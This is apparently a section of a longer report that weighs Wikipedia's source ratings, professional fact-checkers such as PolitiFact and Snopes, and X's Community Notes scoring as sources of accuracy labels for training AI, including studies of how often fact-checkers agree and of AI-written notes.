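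The list contains some evidence that editors don't simply sort outlets by their politics. They have deprecated the left-wing site Occupy Democrats and rate Daily Kos generally unreliable. They accept *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Daily Telegraph*, which have conservative opinion pages. But these examples don't rule out that editors judge liberal outlets more leniently.

The political scientist Sverrir Steinsson found that as Wikipedia's editors took a firmer line against pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, many editors more sympathetic to such views, or to conservatism, left the project. He thinks the result is an encyclopedia that opposes pseudoscience and that people perceive as leaning liberal. The change may well have made articles on vaccines more accurate. But in a vote on whether a newspaper's political coverage is fair, losing one side of the argument could make the remaining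 editors agree more without making them more likely to be right.

Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's other co-founder, proposed a project to change the rules on how the site represents different viewpoints, religions, parties and nationalities. In June 2026, editors banned him indefinitely for "canvassing", or recruiting supporters outside Wikipedia to influence its decisions, a charge he denies. In *Wikipedia bans co-founder indefinitely for promoting ‘anti-bias initiative’*, Bandler (2026) reports Sanger's view that editors punished him for trying to protect disfavoured groups and opinions, and that the site has become a "mob-rule anarchy".

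Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* (2026) gives the opposing view. Its author, Britta Gustafson, has edited Wikipedia since its first year. She writes that Sanger was free to propose his project, but that inviting only one side rigs a discussion and hides from other editors who is taking part and why.

Goldman's guru argument gives the rule some support, since followers who vote as their leader asks add almost nothing to his own vote. But the rule can't make existing editors independent of one another. A ban can be justified under the rules even if the complaint behind the banned person's campaign is partly right.

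Gustafson also concedes that the rules work unevenly. The most popular articles are often thorough, but less popular ones don't consistently get the same attention. She has recently had to repair bias and disinformation in articles on subjects including the regulation of AI and politicians in the Balkans. In her experience, editors win disputes by bringing better sources and going through the procedures patiently. That favours people with time to spare, who aren't necessarily the people who know most.

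### What researchers have measured

In *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia*, Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues (2023) found that the share of sentences lacking a citation, among those that needed one, fell by 20 percentage points in a decade, to less than half. The share of references to sources that editors considered unreliable stayed below 1%.

The ratings seem to affect what editors do. After the community deprecated or blacklisted a source, the median citation to it survived less than a third as long as before. New editors who had worked on an article alongside experienced ones were later better at recognising unreliable sources. This suggests that people can learn to judge sources on the job, which is encouraging for anyone who hires non-expert labelers.

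The figure of less than 1% mainly shows that editors follow their own ratings, since the same community rates the sources and removes the references. A bad website that nobody has discussed doesn't count against an article, and Wikipedia cites far more websites than the several hundred sources on the list. The study also didn't test whether each cited page contained the claim or whether the claim was true.

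Somebody has to ask experts whether an encyclopedia's articles are true. The journal *Nature* did so in 2005, when it sent scientists matching articles from Wikipedia and *Encyclopaedia Britannica* without telling them which was which. In 42 pairs, the scientists found 162 errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in *Britannica*, with four serious errors in each. *Britannica* disputed the method, and both encyclopedias have changed a great deal since. Still, it was remarkable that a four-year-old project anyone could edit came that close to an encyclopedia with paid expert contributors.

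The English Wikipedia's source ratings don't bind editors in other languages. In *A Comparative Study of Reference Reliability in Multiple Language Editions of Wikipedia* (2023), Baigutanova and colleagues examined more than 5 million articles and found that sources English editors distrusted continued to appear in other editions. The Persian Wikipedia relies heavily on Iranian state media. In 2022, a European Union team that tracks disinformation found that the Russian, Arabic, Spanish and other editions cited pro-Russian sites that English editors had blacklisted.

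Editors in another language may sometimes know their own press better. A Swedish editor, for example, is probably a better judge of a Swedish local paper than an American is. But government pressure, or ignorance that a source is bad, could produce the same pattern. A developer that trains a model on every edition takes in all of these standards, so the model may learn different facts about the same war from different languages.

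Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia, with its AI model, Grok, writing the articles and choosing the sources. The following month, Triedman and Mantzarlis published *What did Elon change?*, an analysis of nearly the whole site. They found that much of the text closely followed Wikipedia's, although the articles were much longer. The references were very different, and Grokipedia cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors rate as generally unreliable or have blacklisted. These included dozens of citations to Infowars, a conspiracy site, and Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum.

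Wikipedia was likely to do better than Grokipedia on Wikipedia's own source ratings, so Triedman and Mantzarlis also used quality scores from outside researchers. By those scores too, Grokipedia cited more low-quality sources. A bad reference doesn't prove that the sentence it supports is false, and an article about neo-Nazis might have reason to cite a neo-Nazi forum. But a reader who can't judge the sentence has to rely on the source, and Grokipedia's sources give that reader less reason to believe it. Wikipedia's editors have since deprecated Grokipedia as a source.

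### The expert problem moves to the sources

Novice Wikipedia editors can usually check whether a source contains a claim, much as raters did for WebGPT and GopherCite. Unlike those projects, Wikipedia also has a public procedure for deciding which sources to trust. An editor with no medical training can use it to reject a drug dose listed on an anonymous website, accept one from a national drug reference, and give reasons that other novices can check.

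Deciding about sources also saves a lot of work. Suppose one discussion leads editors to take 10,000 claims from a newspaper that is wrong 2% of the time instead of one that is wrong 6% of the time. They avoid 400 errors without identifying any of them. But the 200 remaining errors now cite a respected newspaper, and a mistaken rating can do as much damage as a correct one prevents. It therefore matters that anyone can read the arguments behind a rating and reopen them, as editors repeatedly did with Fox News.

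The rules don't remove the need for experts. *Verifiable but not false* acknowledges that spotting a falsehood often takes expertise in the subject. Suppose a respected textbook misprints a child's dose as 25 milligrams per kilogram. An editor who knows no pharmacology could copy it into an article in good faith, and others could defend it with a valid citation. A pharmacist would see the error, but her word alone would carry no more authority than Nuujinn's call to the artist. But she could find the correct dose in a national drug reference and cite it. Other editors could then see that the sources conflict and that the figure of 25 appears in only one textbook.

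## Fact-checking organisations: named checkers, shown evidence and published verdicts

Unlike Wikipedia editors, fact-checking organisations can publish what they learn from their own interviews. Their reporters also read official records, and they give verdicts under their own names with a list of sources that readers can check. AI researchers have collected hundreds of thousands of these verdicts to train and test models. How far a developer should rely on these verdicts depends on how the organisations reach them and how much of the reasoning researchers keep when they turn a verdict into a label.

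### From a post on X to "Half True"

In October 2023, after a mass shooting in Maine, the gun-control campaigner Shannon Watts wrote on X that it was "harder to buy Sudafed than an AR-15 in Maine". Sudafed is a decongestant and an AR-15 is a semi-automatic rifle. PolitiFact, an American organisation that rates political claims, called this "Half True". Susca's *PolitiFact* (2023) contains an outside assessor's review of a dozen fact-checks, including this one, and PolitiFact's own account of its method.

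PolitiFact's journalists look for claims that rest on a verifiable fact, sound wrong or misleading, are important, and are likely to spread. They also ask whether an ordinary person would wonder if the claim was true. They skip opinions and obvious slips of the tongue. Watts's post was a natural choice, since the laws on guns and medicines are on record and other people had made the same claim.

The reporter then tries to contact the speaker and ask for evidence. PolitiFact tells its reporters to see what other fact-checkers have found, search the Web and databases, consult a variety of experts, and prefer original documents to second-hand accounts. For the Sudafed claim, reporter Louis Jacobson listed 15 sources. They included federal answers to common questions about gun sales and Justice Department guidance on the 2005 law that restricts Sudafed because people can make methamphetamine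 from it. He also emailed two groups with opposing interests in the answer, the gun-control group Giffords and the gun industry's trade association.

Jacobson found that whether a gun is easier to buy than Sudafed depends on the seller. A licensed dealer has to make the buyer fill in a federal form and pass an FBI background check. These requirements are mostly stricter than the rules for Sudafed. If the seller is unlicensed, the gun is probably easier to buy.

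At PolitiFact, the reporter suggests a rating and settles on it with an editor, who takes the draft to two more editors. They discuss whether the claim is literally true, whether it can be read another way, whether the speaker proved it, and how PolitiFact has rated similar claims. The three editors then vote, and two votes decide the rating. The ratings are True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False and Pants on Fire, which is for false claims that are also ridiculous. Half True means that a claim is partly accurate but leaves out important details or takes things out of context, so it fits a claim that is true of only some sellers.

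After publication, anyone can report a mistake to PolitiFact. If fixing it changes the rating or the general picture, PolitiFact puts a correction at the top of the article and keeps a copy of the old version. Smaller factual corrections go at the bottom. In June 2023, for instance, it corrected an article that had placed a conversation involving Donald Trump in Florida instead of New Jersey. PolitiFact says the vast majority of its corrections leave the rating unchanged and calls this "a testament to our process". Its process may be the reason, but it is also much easier for a reader to prove that a place name is wrong than to prove that a claim rated Half True should have been Mostly False, and PolitiFact itself decides which complaints have merit.

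### The International Fact-Checking Network's code

Goldman suggested that a novice could look for people who appraise experts. Fact-checkers have such people at the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which certifies organisations that follow its code. The IFCN's *The commitments of the Code of Principles* sets out five commitments:

1. to be fair and non-partisan, applying the same standard whoever made a claim and not concentrating on one side
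2. to identify sources in enough detail for readers to repeat the work, using the best primary sources available
3. to disclose who runs the organisation and who funds it, including every source of at least 5% of an independent organisation's revenue
4. to explain how it chooses and checks claims, show evidence on both sides, and contact the speaker where possible
5. to publish a corrections policy and follow it

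An assessor tests each applicant against 31 criteria, and the IFCN's advisory board reviews the result. Six of the criteria concern eligibility. For example, an applicant must publish at least one fact-check a week on average, and no state, party or politician may control its editorial work.

Susca found that PolitiFact met every criterion, but she was concerned that it didn't explain how it made money from its partnerships with Meta and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and that its corrections policy took too many clicks to find.

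Much of the code covers things a layperson can check, such as whether an article names its sources. But an organisation could meet those requirements and still misread its documents, and no criterion requires assessors to reach their own verdict. Even the checks on procedure can be superficial. Susca used the Sudafed article to test whether PolitiFact contacts speakers. She quoted its explanation of gun law at length and called it thorough, but she didn't mention whether anyone had contacted Watts, and none of the 15 sources she lists is a reply from Watts. PolitiFact may well have tried to reach Watts, but the assessment provides no evidence that it did.

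The assessor's employer can also create a conflict of interest. The Poynter Institute, a journalism school in Florida, owns PolitiFact and runs the IFCN. Outside assessors reduce this conflict without removing it. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network has a separate code, under which two independent assessors evaluate each applicant blindly, according to Full Fact's *International networks*. Full Fact is a British fact-checking charity that belongs to both networks. Comparing two assessments can at least reveal that one assessor was careless.

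### Uscinski and Butler's criticism

A fact-checker can follow every rule in the code and still ask a question that has no factual answer. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) argued that fact-checkers often ask such questions. They objected to how fact-checkers select claims, divide statements into facts, and rate predictions and claims about causes. PolitiFact's published verdicts, some issued after the paper, help to show why each objection matters.

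Fact-checkers choose which of a politician's claims to check rather than sampling them at random. PolitiFact picks claims that sound wrong and tries to cover both parties "without keeping count". This is a sensible way to find falsehoods, but it makes a politician's collected ratings a poor measure of honesty. Suppose two senators each make 1,000 checkable claims, 50 of them false. If reporters check 20 suspicious claims from the first senator and 20 ordinary claims from the second, they might find 15 falsehoods from the first and one from the second, although the senators are equally truthful.

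A single sentence can also contain several factual claims. In 2023 the Florida governor Ron DeSantis said that Trump and the Republicans had provided $400 million for mail ballots in March 2020. PolitiFact treated this as one statement and rated it Half True, because some of the money went to other things. A fact-checker who agreed with PolitiFact about the facts but split the sentence could have rated the amount True and the purpose False.

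Fact-checkers also rate predictions, which no evidence can yet settle. PolitiFact rated Barack Obama's promise "If you like your health care plan, you can keep it" True in 2008, then named it the Lie of the Year in 2013. IVN's *How Reliable Are Fact Check Sources?* (2014), an opinion article, uses the reversal to question fact-checkers' reliability. Congress didn't pass Obama's health law until 2010, so in 2008 a fact-checker could at most say whether the promise matched his proposal.

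Causal claims often depend on what would have happened otherwise. Vice President Kamala Harris said the administration's economic policies were reducing inflation, and PolitiFact rated the claim Mostly False. Economists gave more credit to cheaper oil, a slowdown in China and higher interest rates, which the White House doesn't control. They may well have been right, but no document records what inflation would have been under different policies.

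Uscinski and Butler thought that all these practices rest on a "naïve political epistemology", the assumption that facts are unambiguous and so not open to genuine political debate. A fact-checker who assumes this will see a politician with a different view as lying, to one degree or another.

### Amazeen's reply and the rejoinder

Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that the critics had made a selection error of their own by generalising about all fact-checking from examples from several organisations that didn't check facts regularly or consistently. Amazeen added that the critics gave no figures for how common the faults were. She reported a study in which fact-checkers agreed to a high degree, and argued that fact-checking would be important for as long as politicians deceived people in unambiguous ways.

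Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)*, replied to Amazeen that shared political bias could explain the agreement among fact-checkers as easily as shared access to the truth. He added that Amazeen had ignored the difference between verifiable facts and claims about the future or about disputed causes.

Uscinski is right that agreement alone doesn't establish accuracy. PolitiFact's reporters look at what other fact-checkers have found, so their verdicts aren't fully independent. But "as easily" is too strong for many claims. If two organisations say that members of Congress haven't had a pay rise since 2009, anyone can look up the salaries, and political bias is a poor explanation of why both reports match the record.

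Amazeen's figures don't answer the objection about predictions and causes, since two fact-checkers can agree on a forecast before anyone knows the outcome. But the objection is a reason for PolitiFact to apply its stated rule of checking only verifiable facts more strictly, rather than a reason to give up fact-checking. For example, PolitiFact later checked President Biden's statement that, according to the Congressional Budget Office, a law would save the government $160 billion over ten years. It could confirm that the office had projected savings of $161.7 billion without knowing whether the money would be saved.

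### How often fact-checkers agree

Researchers have reached very different conclusions about how well fact-checkers agree, partly because they count agreement differently. Amazeen studied verdicts on political advertisements from the 2008 and 2012 US presidential elections. She counted two checkers as agreeing if both found a claim inaccurate, even if one found a slight exaggeration and the other an outrageous falsehood, because the organisations' scales didn't line up. For example, the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker awarded from one Pinocchio for shading the facts to four for "whoppers", and one Pinocchio didn't consistently correspond to PolitiFact's Mostly True.

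The political scientist Chloe Lim compared the same two organisations and seemed to find much more conflict. A preliminary version of her study matched 71 claims by candidates in the 2016 election and reported that 14 of 70 had received "two completely opposite ratings". Writing for Poynter (2017), the former fact-checker Alexios Mantzarlis found no claim in her figures that one organisation had rated fully true and the other fully or mostly false. Lim had converted both scales to five steps and then split them into two groups just below the middle step, so Half True and Mostly False fell on opposite sides. At least seven of the 15 conflicts Mantzarlis counted were between neighbouring steps.

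The treatment of the scale can decide whether the same pair of ratings counts as agreement:

| PolitiFact | *Washington Post* | Five separate steps | Scale cut below the middle | All inaccuracy counted as one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | One Pinocchio | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |
| Half True | Three Pinocchios | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |
| Mostly False | Four Pinocchios | Disagree | Agree | Agree |

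In the version that Lim published in 2018, 77 claims appeared in both PolitiFact's 1,178 fact-checks and the *Post*'s 325, according to Wikipedia's *Fact checking*. The Washington Stand, a conservative outlet, reports that the two organisations gave 49 of the 77 the same rating on the five-step scale, with a kappa of 0.47. Ordinary kappa gives a one-step disagreement the same weight as a four-step one. The organisations agreed well on obvious truths and falsehoods, but much less in the middle of the scale.

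Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, found a similar pattern in claims that Trump made as president. They took 513 claims that PolitiFact had rated Half True or worse and looked for them in the *Post*'s database of his false and misleading statements. Two people matched the claims by wording, topic and date, and found 77.4% of them there. Where both organisations had graded how false a claim was, their grades correlated at only 0.45. The organisations agreed almost perfectly on Pants on Fire claims, but Half True claims received a seemingly random number of Pinocchios.

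Markowitz and colleagues conclude that fact-checkers almost always agree on whether a claim is true or false. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because the *Post* left claims it judged true out of its database. A claim that PolitiFact called false and the *Post* thought true would therefore be missing, so some of the 22.6% that didn't match could be hidden disagreements. More reassuringly, of 64 claims that PolitiFact had rated True or Mostly True, only one appeared in the *Post*'s list of falsehoods.

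The four researchers also checked ten of the matched claims themselves, without using published fact-checks. All four reached the same answer on eight claims, and three agreed on the other two. This is a rare attempt to test the verdicts as well as the agreement between them. But the sample was tiny, and the researchers knew both organisations had already found fault with every claim in it.

### One contradiction in 749 claims

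The largest comparison seems to show near-perfect agreement. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, collected 11,639 articles from Snopes, a site that began by investigating rumours, and 10,710 from PolitiFact, all published between January 2016 and August 2022. They matched claims using a program that compared their wording and gave more weight to rare words, and tuned it on Lim's hand-matched pairs. The program found a PolitiFact match for 749 of the Snopes claims.

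Snopes and PolitiFact gave the same rating in 521 cases (69.6%). Lee and colleagues then read the other 228 and sorted them by the reason for the difference:

| Reason for different ratings | Claims |
|---|---|
| Snopes has extra categories, such as "Miscaptioned" | 98 |
| The organisations focused on different aspects | 59 |
| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 |
| Snopes called the claim unproven and PolitiFact called it false | 13 |
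| The verdicts contradicted each other | 1 |

So the organisations contradicted each other only once, although nearly a third of their ratings differed. The single contradiction is reassuring for readers worried that the articles conflict, but a developer who trains on the ratings alone has to deal with all 228 differences.

In some of the 228 pairs, the organisations agreed on the facts but chose different verdicts. Snopes and PolitiFact both found that members of Congress had not given themselves a 21% pay rise in 2022, but Snopes rated the claim False and PolitiFact rated it Mostly False because a spending bill had increased lawmakers' office budgets. Other differences arose because the matching program paired different claims. Snopes rated True the claim that five people died in the Capitol riot, and the program matched this with a consistent PolitiFact verdict, which rated False the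 claim that only one person died that day. Excluding the 57 mismatched pairs would raise the share of identical ratings to 75%. However, Lee and colleagues read only the pairs with different ratings, so mistaken matches with the same rating still counted as agreement.

The studies are also limited because they can compare verdicts only on claims that both organisations checked. Lee and colleagues found matches for less than 7% of either organisation's claims. Markowitz and colleagues found much more overlap because the *Post* tried to record every false or misleading statement Trump made, and listed 30,573. When organisations choose claims separately, the ones they both check are probably mostly famous, and nobody knows whether they would agree equally well on the rest.

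### What a label leaves out

By June 2024, the Duke Reporters' Lab, the research centre behind Ryan's *2026 census* (2026) of fact-checkers, had gathered verdicts on more than 240,000 claims in a free dataset called Fact-Check Insights. Many fact-checkers tag their articles with the claim, the speaker, the date and the rating, so a program can collect these details. Some researchers planned to use the data to test how well language models check facts, and a Polish team was using it to build a tool that detects false information.

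The one contradiction that Lee and colleagues found, between PolitiFact and Snopes, shows how much of the original statement such an entry can lose. In a 2014 column, the Republican politician Ben Carson wrote that "anyone caught involved in voter fraud" should be deported at once and lose citizenship. PolitiFact recorded the claim as Carson saying that "illegal immigrants caught voting should be stripped of their citizenship" and rated it Mostly False. Snopes rated a nearly identical claim Mostly True.

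Neither organisation disputes what Carson wrote. Their articles show that they differed because Snopes took "anyone" to mean immigrants in the country illegally, while PolitiFact thought it could include any American. His sentence gives some support to each reading, since countries normally deport only foreigners but only a citizen can lose citizenship.

Lee and colleagues' dataset records the claim, rating, date, author and web address, but has no field for Carson's sentence or for either organisation's reasoning. In one comparison, they merged Mostly True with True as "Real", and Mostly False with False as "Fake". A developer who did the same would train a model on two almost identical sentences with opposite labels. Keeping only PolitiFact's entry would remove the conflict, but the model might then learn that Carson never said anything like it. If processing also removed the words "Ben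 Carson said", the label would apply to a policy proposal, which can't be true or false in the way a quotation can.

Watts's claim has the same problem in a simpler form. If a developer counts Half True as true, the model learns that Sudafed is harder to buy than a rifle, and if the developer counts it as false, the model learns the opposite. The answer depends on whether the seller has a licence, but that information is only in the article, not in the label.

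"False" can also mean that nobody has proved a claim. PolitiFact puts the burden of proof on the speaker and rates claims on what people know at the time. In 2012, Senator Harry Reid said someone had told him that the presidential candidate Mitt Romney had paid no taxes for ten years. PolitiFact rated the claim Pants on Fire, but Nieman Lab points out that somebody probably did tell Reid this, and that outsiders couldn't know whether the story was true. Snopes has a separate rating for such cases, which it used in April 2021 for a claim that the rapper DMX had received a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. Three days later, PolitiFact cited Snopes's article and rated the claim False, which would look like a disagreement in a dataset without dates.

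Selection also affects the labels. In Lee and colleagues' data, 10.95% of PolitiFact's verdicts were True or Mostly True, compared with 28.65% of Snopes's. A program that labelled every PolitiFact claim as neither True nor Mostly True would be right about 89% of the time without reading any of them. A model trained on these labels could learn to distrust political claims in general, or to recognise how each organisation phrases them, instead of learning which claims are false.

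Fact-checkers also publish too few verdicts to label a developer's data. The 22,349 articles that Snopes and PolitiFact published in almost seven years cover about as many claims as 2,000 of the chatbot answers that Niwa and colleagues checked. Fact-checkers' verdicts are more useful for testing other labelers or AI judges, provided that each verdict is kept with the reasons for it, as AVeriTeC does with the evidence.

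*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* describes a circular problem like the one in Goldman's account of track records. Computer scientists who train AI to resist misinformation can't confirm the labels without a reliable process behind them, and can't confirm the process without correct labels. A developer who has only the labels can't escape this problem, but one who also has the fact-checkers' articles can draw a sample, open the official records they cite, and see whether the verdicts follow. This check still requires trust in the records and won't settle questions such as what caused inflation to fall, but it can expose a fact-checker who misreads documents.

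### After Meta's withdrawal

Much of the money for this work came from Facebook. In December 2016, the company began a partnership in which fact-checkers reviewed viral posts and Facebook showed debunked posts to fewer people. Only signatories of the IFCN's code could join (Poynter, 2018), so the assessors' decisions also affected who could earn money from the programme.

Facebook's owner, Meta, announced in January 2025 that it would end the programme in the United States. Nearly 160 fact-checking projects, about a third of the world's total, were taking part at the time. In an IFCN survey published that March, almost two thirds of responding organisations said they participated, and those participants had received an average of about 45% of their 2024 revenue from Meta. The decision did not end the partnerships elsewhere, but it made fact-checkers in other countries fear they would be next.

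Ryan counted 437 active fact-checking projects on 1 June 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024 but still more than twice as many as at the end of 2016. Ten projects started in 2025 and more than 30 stopped. The United States had 61 at the end of 2025, four fewer than a year earlier. Logically Facts, based in Ireland, closed after losing its income from Meta and TikTok.

The count understates the damage, because a project can stay open with fewer staff. Of the more than 100 fact-checkers in a later IFCN survey, three quarters said they were financially vulnerable or in crisis, and more than a third had cut staff in 2025. The *Washington Post* dropped its Fact Checker column after its long-time author, Glenn Kessler, took a buyout in July 2025. Two studies, one by Lim and one by Markowitz and colleagues, had compared PolitiFact with that column, and nobody can now repeat those comparisons on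 new claims.

In the United States, Meta replaced the professional fact-checkers with a system that relies on its users, similar to Community Notes on X.

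## Community Notes: agreement among people who usually disagree

Replacing professional fact-checkers with ordinary users makes sense only if a group of novices can judge what a single novice can't. Condorcet's calculation shows that they can if each is right more often than not and their errors are independent. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) tested whether this works for the kind of news that fact-checkers handle.

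### Lay crowds against three professionals

Facebook gave the researchers articles that its software had picked out because they were widely shared, seemed likely to be false, or dealt with politics or health. Three professional fact-checkers researched 207 of them. The researchers also recruited 1,128 Americans through Mechanical Turk. Each saw only the headline and opening of 20 articles and spent about 36 seconds per article. Half also saw each article's publisher. Everyone rated the articles on seven scales related to accuracy, and the researchers averaged the seven ratings into one score.

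The professionals' scores correlated with one another at 0.62 on average, and all three gave the same verdict (true, misleading, false or can't tell) on only 49.3% of the articles. The average score from a politically balanced crowd of eight people who knew the publisher correlated with the professionals' average at 0.58, which was not significantly lower than 0.62. Crowds who didn't know the publisher needed twelve people to do about as well. With 22 people who knew the publisher, the correlation reached 0.66, significantly higher than the professionals' correlation with one another.

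That last comparison makes the crowd look better than it was, because an average of three people's scores is steadier than one person's. A fourth professional who agreed with each of the three as well as they agreed among themselves would correlate with their average at 0.62 / √((1 + 2 × 0.62) / 3), or about 0.72. So the crowd of 22 came close to a single professional but didn't beat one. That's still impressive for people who did no research, and Allen and colleagues put the cost of a crowd of ten at about $0.90 an article.

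Individual participants often misjudged headlines. The crowd did worse on articles that divided the professionals, whose verdicts were the study's only standard of truth.

People who see only a headline have to judge it by how plausible it sounds. The researchers note that it is much easier to reject the claim that the earth is a cube than to know whether the Pacific is 34,000 or 36,000 feet deep at its deepest point. A child's dose of paracetamol is similarly hard to judge by plausibility. The researchers also warn that their result may not carry over to systems in which people choose what to rate, since a coordinated group could flood an item with ratings. Twitter had started one such system, Birdwatch, that January.

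### How X scores a note

On X (formerly Twitter), volunteers in the Community Notes program (formerly Birdwatch) write short notes that correct or add context to posts. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). At first, a majority of raters could get a note shown. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) reports that the company replaced majority rule with a "bridging" rule in March 2022. X now shows a note to everyone if "enough contributors from different points of view" rate it as helpful. Meta's *Community Notes* describes a similar requirement for its own platforms.

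X's software doesn't ask anyone about their politics. It estimates viewpoints from the ratings themselves, using this formula:

predicted rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

Here μ is the overall average rating, and i(rater) is how generous a rater tends to be. The factors f(rater) and f(note) are positions on a scale of viewpoints. If they have the same sign, their product is positive, which raises the predicted rating. The note's intercept, i(note), is the approval that generosity and shared viewpoint don't explain. The software chooses the values that best fit millions of actual ratings.

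*Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that the scale matched the main political divide in all 13 countries it studied. In the United States, 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had a negative factor, and 94.6% of notes on posts by Democratic members had a positive one.

Suppose 20 left-leaning raters, each with a factor of −1, and five right-leaning raters, each with a factor of +1, rate two notes. For each rater, the overall average plus the rater's intercept is 0.3.

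| Note | Left-leaning raters who found it helpful | Right-leaning raters who found it helpful | Average rating | Note intercept | Note factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 of 20 | 0 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| B | 16 of 20 | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |

For note A, the formula predicts a rating of 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 from raters on the left and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 from raters on the right, which matches the ratings exactly. For note B, it predicts 0.8 from both sides. A majority vote would treat the two notes alike, but their intercepts differ because the intercept in effect gives each side equal weight, however many raters that side has.

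*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) gives the current thresholds. A note must have an intercept of at least 0.40 and a factor between −0.5 and 0.5, and meet some further conditions, such as a minimum surplus of helpful ratings. Note A fails both the intercept and factor thresholds.

Note B passes in this simplified version, but X would probably not show it yet. X's software also penalises large values, and Laprevotte calculates that the penalty on a note's intercept has the same effect as about nine extra ratings of zero. With 25 ratings, B's intercept would shrink from 0.5 to 0.5 × 25 / 34, or 0.37. It would need about 36 similar ratings to reach 0.40. The penalty prevents a few friends from getting a note published by themselves, but it also delays good notes that few people rate.

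X recalculates the scores every hour, so a note can disappear from under a post as more ratings arrive (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026). The note's status locks when it is two weeks old. Since late 2025, X has also used a second scoring model under which notes can appear with fewer ratings.

### How accurate the notes are, and how many appear

The most encouraging evidence on accuracy is a study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines by Matthew Allen and others, which found 97% of the notes entirely accurate. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes, cite it in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, but the study itself appeared in the medical journal *JAMA*. The figure is more impressive because vaccines are a politically charged subject. But they are also unusually well documented, so notes about a battle or a breaking scandal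 may be less accurate.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that, by March 2025, X had shown 11.97% of the notes that called a post misleading. Raters had agreed that another 2.81% were unhelpful, and the remaining 85% had no verdict. Laprevotte puts the share that X shows at 9%.

Notes often go without a verdict because too few people rate them rather than because raters disagree. Laprevotte looked at 529,847 unresolved notes that met all the main conditions except the required intercept. About a third would have passed if they had received more ratings like the ones they already had. But 44.3% of the older notes in this group received no further ratings from established raters after their first day.

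The notes that do appear tend to arrive late. In early 2025, half of them took more than about 15 hours after the original post to reach helpful status. Laprevotte reports an average of 26 hours and says that about 80% of a post's engagement has usually happened before a note becomes visible. Such a delay makes a public correction much less effective, but it would hardly matter for a label in training data.

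Notes seldom cite professional fact-checkers directly. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found links to them in 3.5% of proposed notes, compared with at least 25.9% for established news outlets, 17.4% for other posts on X and 8.9% for Wikipedia. Some of those news articles and Wikipedia pages presumably rest on fact-checkers' work, so more than 3.5% of proposed notes may depend on it.

### True notes that X withheld

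A rule that requires both sides to agree should struggle most with subjects on which the sides disagree. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared notes about four elections with all notes from the same weeks:

| Election | Election notes shown | All notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

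By contrast, X showed 39% of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation, which no party defends. These figures alone don't prove that the rule suppresses accurate notes, because people may write worse notes about elections. Testing this requires looking at notes whose accuracy is easy to establish.

*Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) describes such a case. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, a rumour spread that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. In fact, the Associated Press's automated feed had updated some candidates' totals a minute before it updated Pratt's, and someone took a screenshot in between. County records showed that Pratt gained 21,870 votes across the two updates, more than either of his main rivals, and a federal prosecutor appointed by the Trump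 administration confirmed that the rumour was false.

DiResta found 60 notes on 29 posts that repeated the rumour and had a combined 25 million views or so. Fifty-one of the notes correctly rejected the rumour, and X showed none of them. Nearly all of the notes had plenty of ratings but no consensus. Eight other notes defended the rumour, and X didn't show those either. So the rule kept false notes off the posts, but it also kept off accurate notes that anyone could check against the official count.

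She chose this case because the system had failed, so it can't show how often such failures happen. But ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, also found that accurate, well-sourced notes on politically charged events frequently went unpublished. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, simulated ratings of notes whose helpfulness they knew, and also found that the algorithm suppressed a substantial fraction of the helpful ones.

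### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, AI programs have also written notes, while people still rate them. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a report by the think tank R Street, found that X showed 18.0% of AI-written notes and 8.9% of human-written ones over the first seven months. The comparison is a little unfair to people because 17.6% of their notes argued that a post was not misleading, and X doesn't display such notes. Excluding them would raise the human rate to at most about 11%.

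Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, found the opposite when they ran their own AI writer on X for three months. It wrote 1,614 notes, and X showed 13.07% of them, compared with 18.02% of the 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same posts. But the program could only work on posts that enough users had already flagged, so its notes often came later and collected fewer ratings (a median of 22, compared with 51). Fewer ratings mean a lower score, as note B showed. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones (0.21, compared with 0.18).

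Individual raters also preferred the AI's notes, by about 0.10 on the scale from 0 to 1 among neutral and left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. Raters' comments suggest they found the AI's language more neutral and its sources better. Neither study checked whether the notes were true.

Miller and colleagues report that by June 2026, one AI writer run by X's team, the Community Writer, was producing 52% of the notes X showed. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had notes only from AI. AI writers still depend on human reporting, since the sources they cite most include Reuters, the BBC, Snopes and PolitiFact.

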